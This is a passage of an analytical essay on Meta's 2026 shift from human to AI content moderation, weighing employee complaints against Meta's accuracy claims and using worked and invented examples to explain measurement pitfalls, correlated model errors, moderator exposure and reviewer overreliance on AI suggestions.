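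By June, AI was handling half of Meta's review tasks, and the company planned to raise this to 90% by the end of the year, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026). According to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), the target applies to specific content formats. If so, people could still review a larger share of other material.

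In November, Meta employees told *The Guardian* that the change had gone badly. They said that AI systems had trouble with nuance, especially outside English, and removed legitimate posts (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes one employee describing "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. Another said it had become harder to reach anyone who could fix a mistake. *Former Meta trainer warns AI content moderation will not keep children safe* (Burne, 2026) reports that the trainer had already warned in September that human reviewers remained essential.

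Meta rejected the employees' description. It said that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more violations.

Both accounts come from people with an interest in the outcome. The employees had seen colleagues lose their jobs, and Meta was defending a large investment. Staff shortages could also explain some of the trouble, since slow appeals would be a problem even if the AI were accurate.

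*Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that the group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times the earlier rate. The count does not show how many takedowns were wrong or whether AI made them, and it may have grown because more people knew where to report a takedown.

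### What the 13% was measured against

Meta must have counted mistakes in its test against some reference answer, but it did not say in its November statement what that was. In March, Meta said it compares the AI's decisions with those of its "most experienced reviewers" before using a system. If the later tests worked the same way, the result means the AI agreed with experienced reviewers more often than ordinary reviewers did.

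This would still be a useful result, since experienced reviewers are probably right more often. But if they misread a policy or a dialect, an AI trained to match them would be counted as correct for making the same mistake, and an ordinary reviewer who understood the post would be counted as wrong. It also matters whether the experienced reviewers saw the AI's decision before making their own, because it may have influenced them.

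The percentages are relative, so the improvement could be modest. Suppose human reviewers find 700 of 1,000 violations and wrongly remove 70 harmless posts. An AI that finds 10% more violations and makes 13% fewer wrongful removals would find 770 and wrongly remove 61. Precision would rise from about 91% to 93%, and 230 violations would remain online.

An average can also hide a decline for some users. In this invented example, the AI makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but nearly twice as many in languages other than English:

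| | Decisions | Human mistakes | AI mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **English** | 9,000 | 900 (10%) | 675 (7.5%) |
| **Other languages** | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 195 (19.5%) |
| **Total** | 10,000 | 1,000 | 870 |

Meta's figure and the employees' complaints could therefore both be accurate. Meta could settle much of the dispute by publishing the results for each language and policy area and explaining how it chose the posts and who set the reference answers. Its overall precision for the first half of 2026 is not enough to do this, because that figure combines decisions by people and software.

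The choice of reference answers can greatly change a result. *HateBuffer* cites a re-analysis by Gordon and colleagues of a model that detects toxic comments. The model had scored 0.95 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. When the researchers allowed for people labelling the same comments inconsistently, the score fell to 0.73.

### Whether AI labels escape human limits

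The best argument for AI labelling is that many of the problems with human labels come from the conditions of the work. People get tired towards the end of a shift and may rush when a company pays them per task, and a model does neither. A developer can give the model the whole policy with every item, and can cheaply repeat thousands of items to check that it answers consistently. Even a model no more accurate than people might be easier to correct, because its mistakes are easier to reproduce.

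People still set the standard that the AI follows. At Meta, people write the policies, train and evaluate the AI, and make the final decision when someone appeals against losing an account. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of a policy that bans "offensive language" without specifying whether people may quote it for educational purposes. A model has to label such quotations without guidance, just as a rater would. Oesterling and colleagues also caution that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision, so that reasoning may not show how the model interpreted the policy.

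Copies of a model usually make the same guess. Suppose a policy bans a slur except when people use it about their own group, and 1,000 people post captions that fit the exception. If 50 moderators share the work and five have misread the exception, they will wrongly remove about 100 captions. If everyone affected appeals and a randomly chosen moderator reviews each case, the moderators will restore about 90 of them. But if one model does all the work and makes the same mistake, it will remove all 1,000 captions and reject every appeal it reviews.

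The single model's mistake is easier to correct once somebody notices it. The company can fix the instruction, run the model again on all 1,000 captions and restore them together. With human moderators, it would first have to find the five who misunderstood. But people outside the system have to be able to spot the model's mistake, which is a reason to keep human appeals and regular audits.

Using several different models should reduce shared errors, but only if the models tend to fail on different items. Models that learned from much the same text may fail on the same ones. In AI training, a developer that replaces human raters with one AI judge could introduce a single preference, such as one for confident wording, into every label. A majority vote among copies of that judge would not remove the preference, just as a vote among human raters would not remove one they share.

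AI labelling can also reduce moderators' total exposure to disturbing posts while increasing the exposure of each moderator who remains. Suppose 100 moderators each review 500 posts a day, including 25 disturbing ones. AI then takes over 90% of the posts, mostly easy ones, and leaves 5,000 for ten moderators. If 1,000 of those are disturbing, the workforce sees 60% fewer disturbing posts, but each remaining moderator sees 100 a day instead of 25. A company could prevent this by keeping more moderators and giving each fewer posts, though it would save less money.

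Someone must also view disturbing material to produce the reference labels. Das and colleagues mention that even labelling ordinary news articles gave some workers nightmares. But the exposure should be far smaller than in full human review, because a reference set can be much smaller than the daily flow of posts.

### Dividing cases between people and AI

The company could let AI decide the cases it is confident about and send the rest to people. This works only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. A model that has misread the slur exception may be very confident about all of those captions, in which case none would reach a person. So the company would also need people to review a random sample of the confident decisions.

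The Reddit results suggest dividing the work slightly differently. Models did better on disputes involving a bot than on disputes between people, so a language model might usefully replace a crude word filter, while moderators keep the cases they would argue about among themselves. Those cases are hard to identify in advance.

Platforms have divided the removal of hate speech between people and software very differently. *HateBuffer* cites a 2024 report from X in which human moderators were involved in 99.75% of more than two million removals for hate speech. On Facebook in the EU, software made about half of such removals in the first half of 2025. These figures describe company choices and do not show which division produced better decisions.

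When AI only advises, people may accept its suggestions too readily. This is called overreliance. Overall accuracy can hide it, as in this invented example with 1,000 posts, of which the AI judges 900 correctly:

| | Correct where the AI was right (900 posts) | Correct where the AI was wrong (100 posts) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewers without suggestions** | 810 | 80 | 890 |
| **AI alone** | 900 | 0 | 900 |
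| **Reviewers with suggestions** | 882 | 20 | 902 |

Reviewers who see the AI's suggestions are the most accurate overall, but they catch only 20 of its 100 mistakes, compared with the 80 they would have caught working alone. A company that uses reviewers mainly to check the AI would lose most of that check even as its accuracy figures improved.

There is little direct evidence on how common this is among moderators. The trial of video hints at Google found little sign of it, but those hints showed moderators where to look and did not propose a final decision. *HateBuffer* also cites studies in which highlighting offensive words or explaining a likely violation made moderators faster. The tools may have helped them see the problem sooner, or the moderators may have checked less carefully.

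A company could measure overreliance by showing the AI's suggestion to a random half of reviewers and comparing the two halves' accuracy on posts where specialists know the suggestion is wrong. If seeing the suggestion lowers accuracy, reviewers could record their own decision before seeing the AI's. This would take longer, so it might be worth doing only for appeals and severe penalties.

For preference labels, a developer would look for a shift in choices rather than a fall in accuracy. If 60% of raters choose Answer A on their own and 75% choose it after learning that the AI prefers it, the suggestion has shifted the result by 15 percentage points. Checking the AI judge against the second set of labels would overstate how closely it matches people's own preferences.
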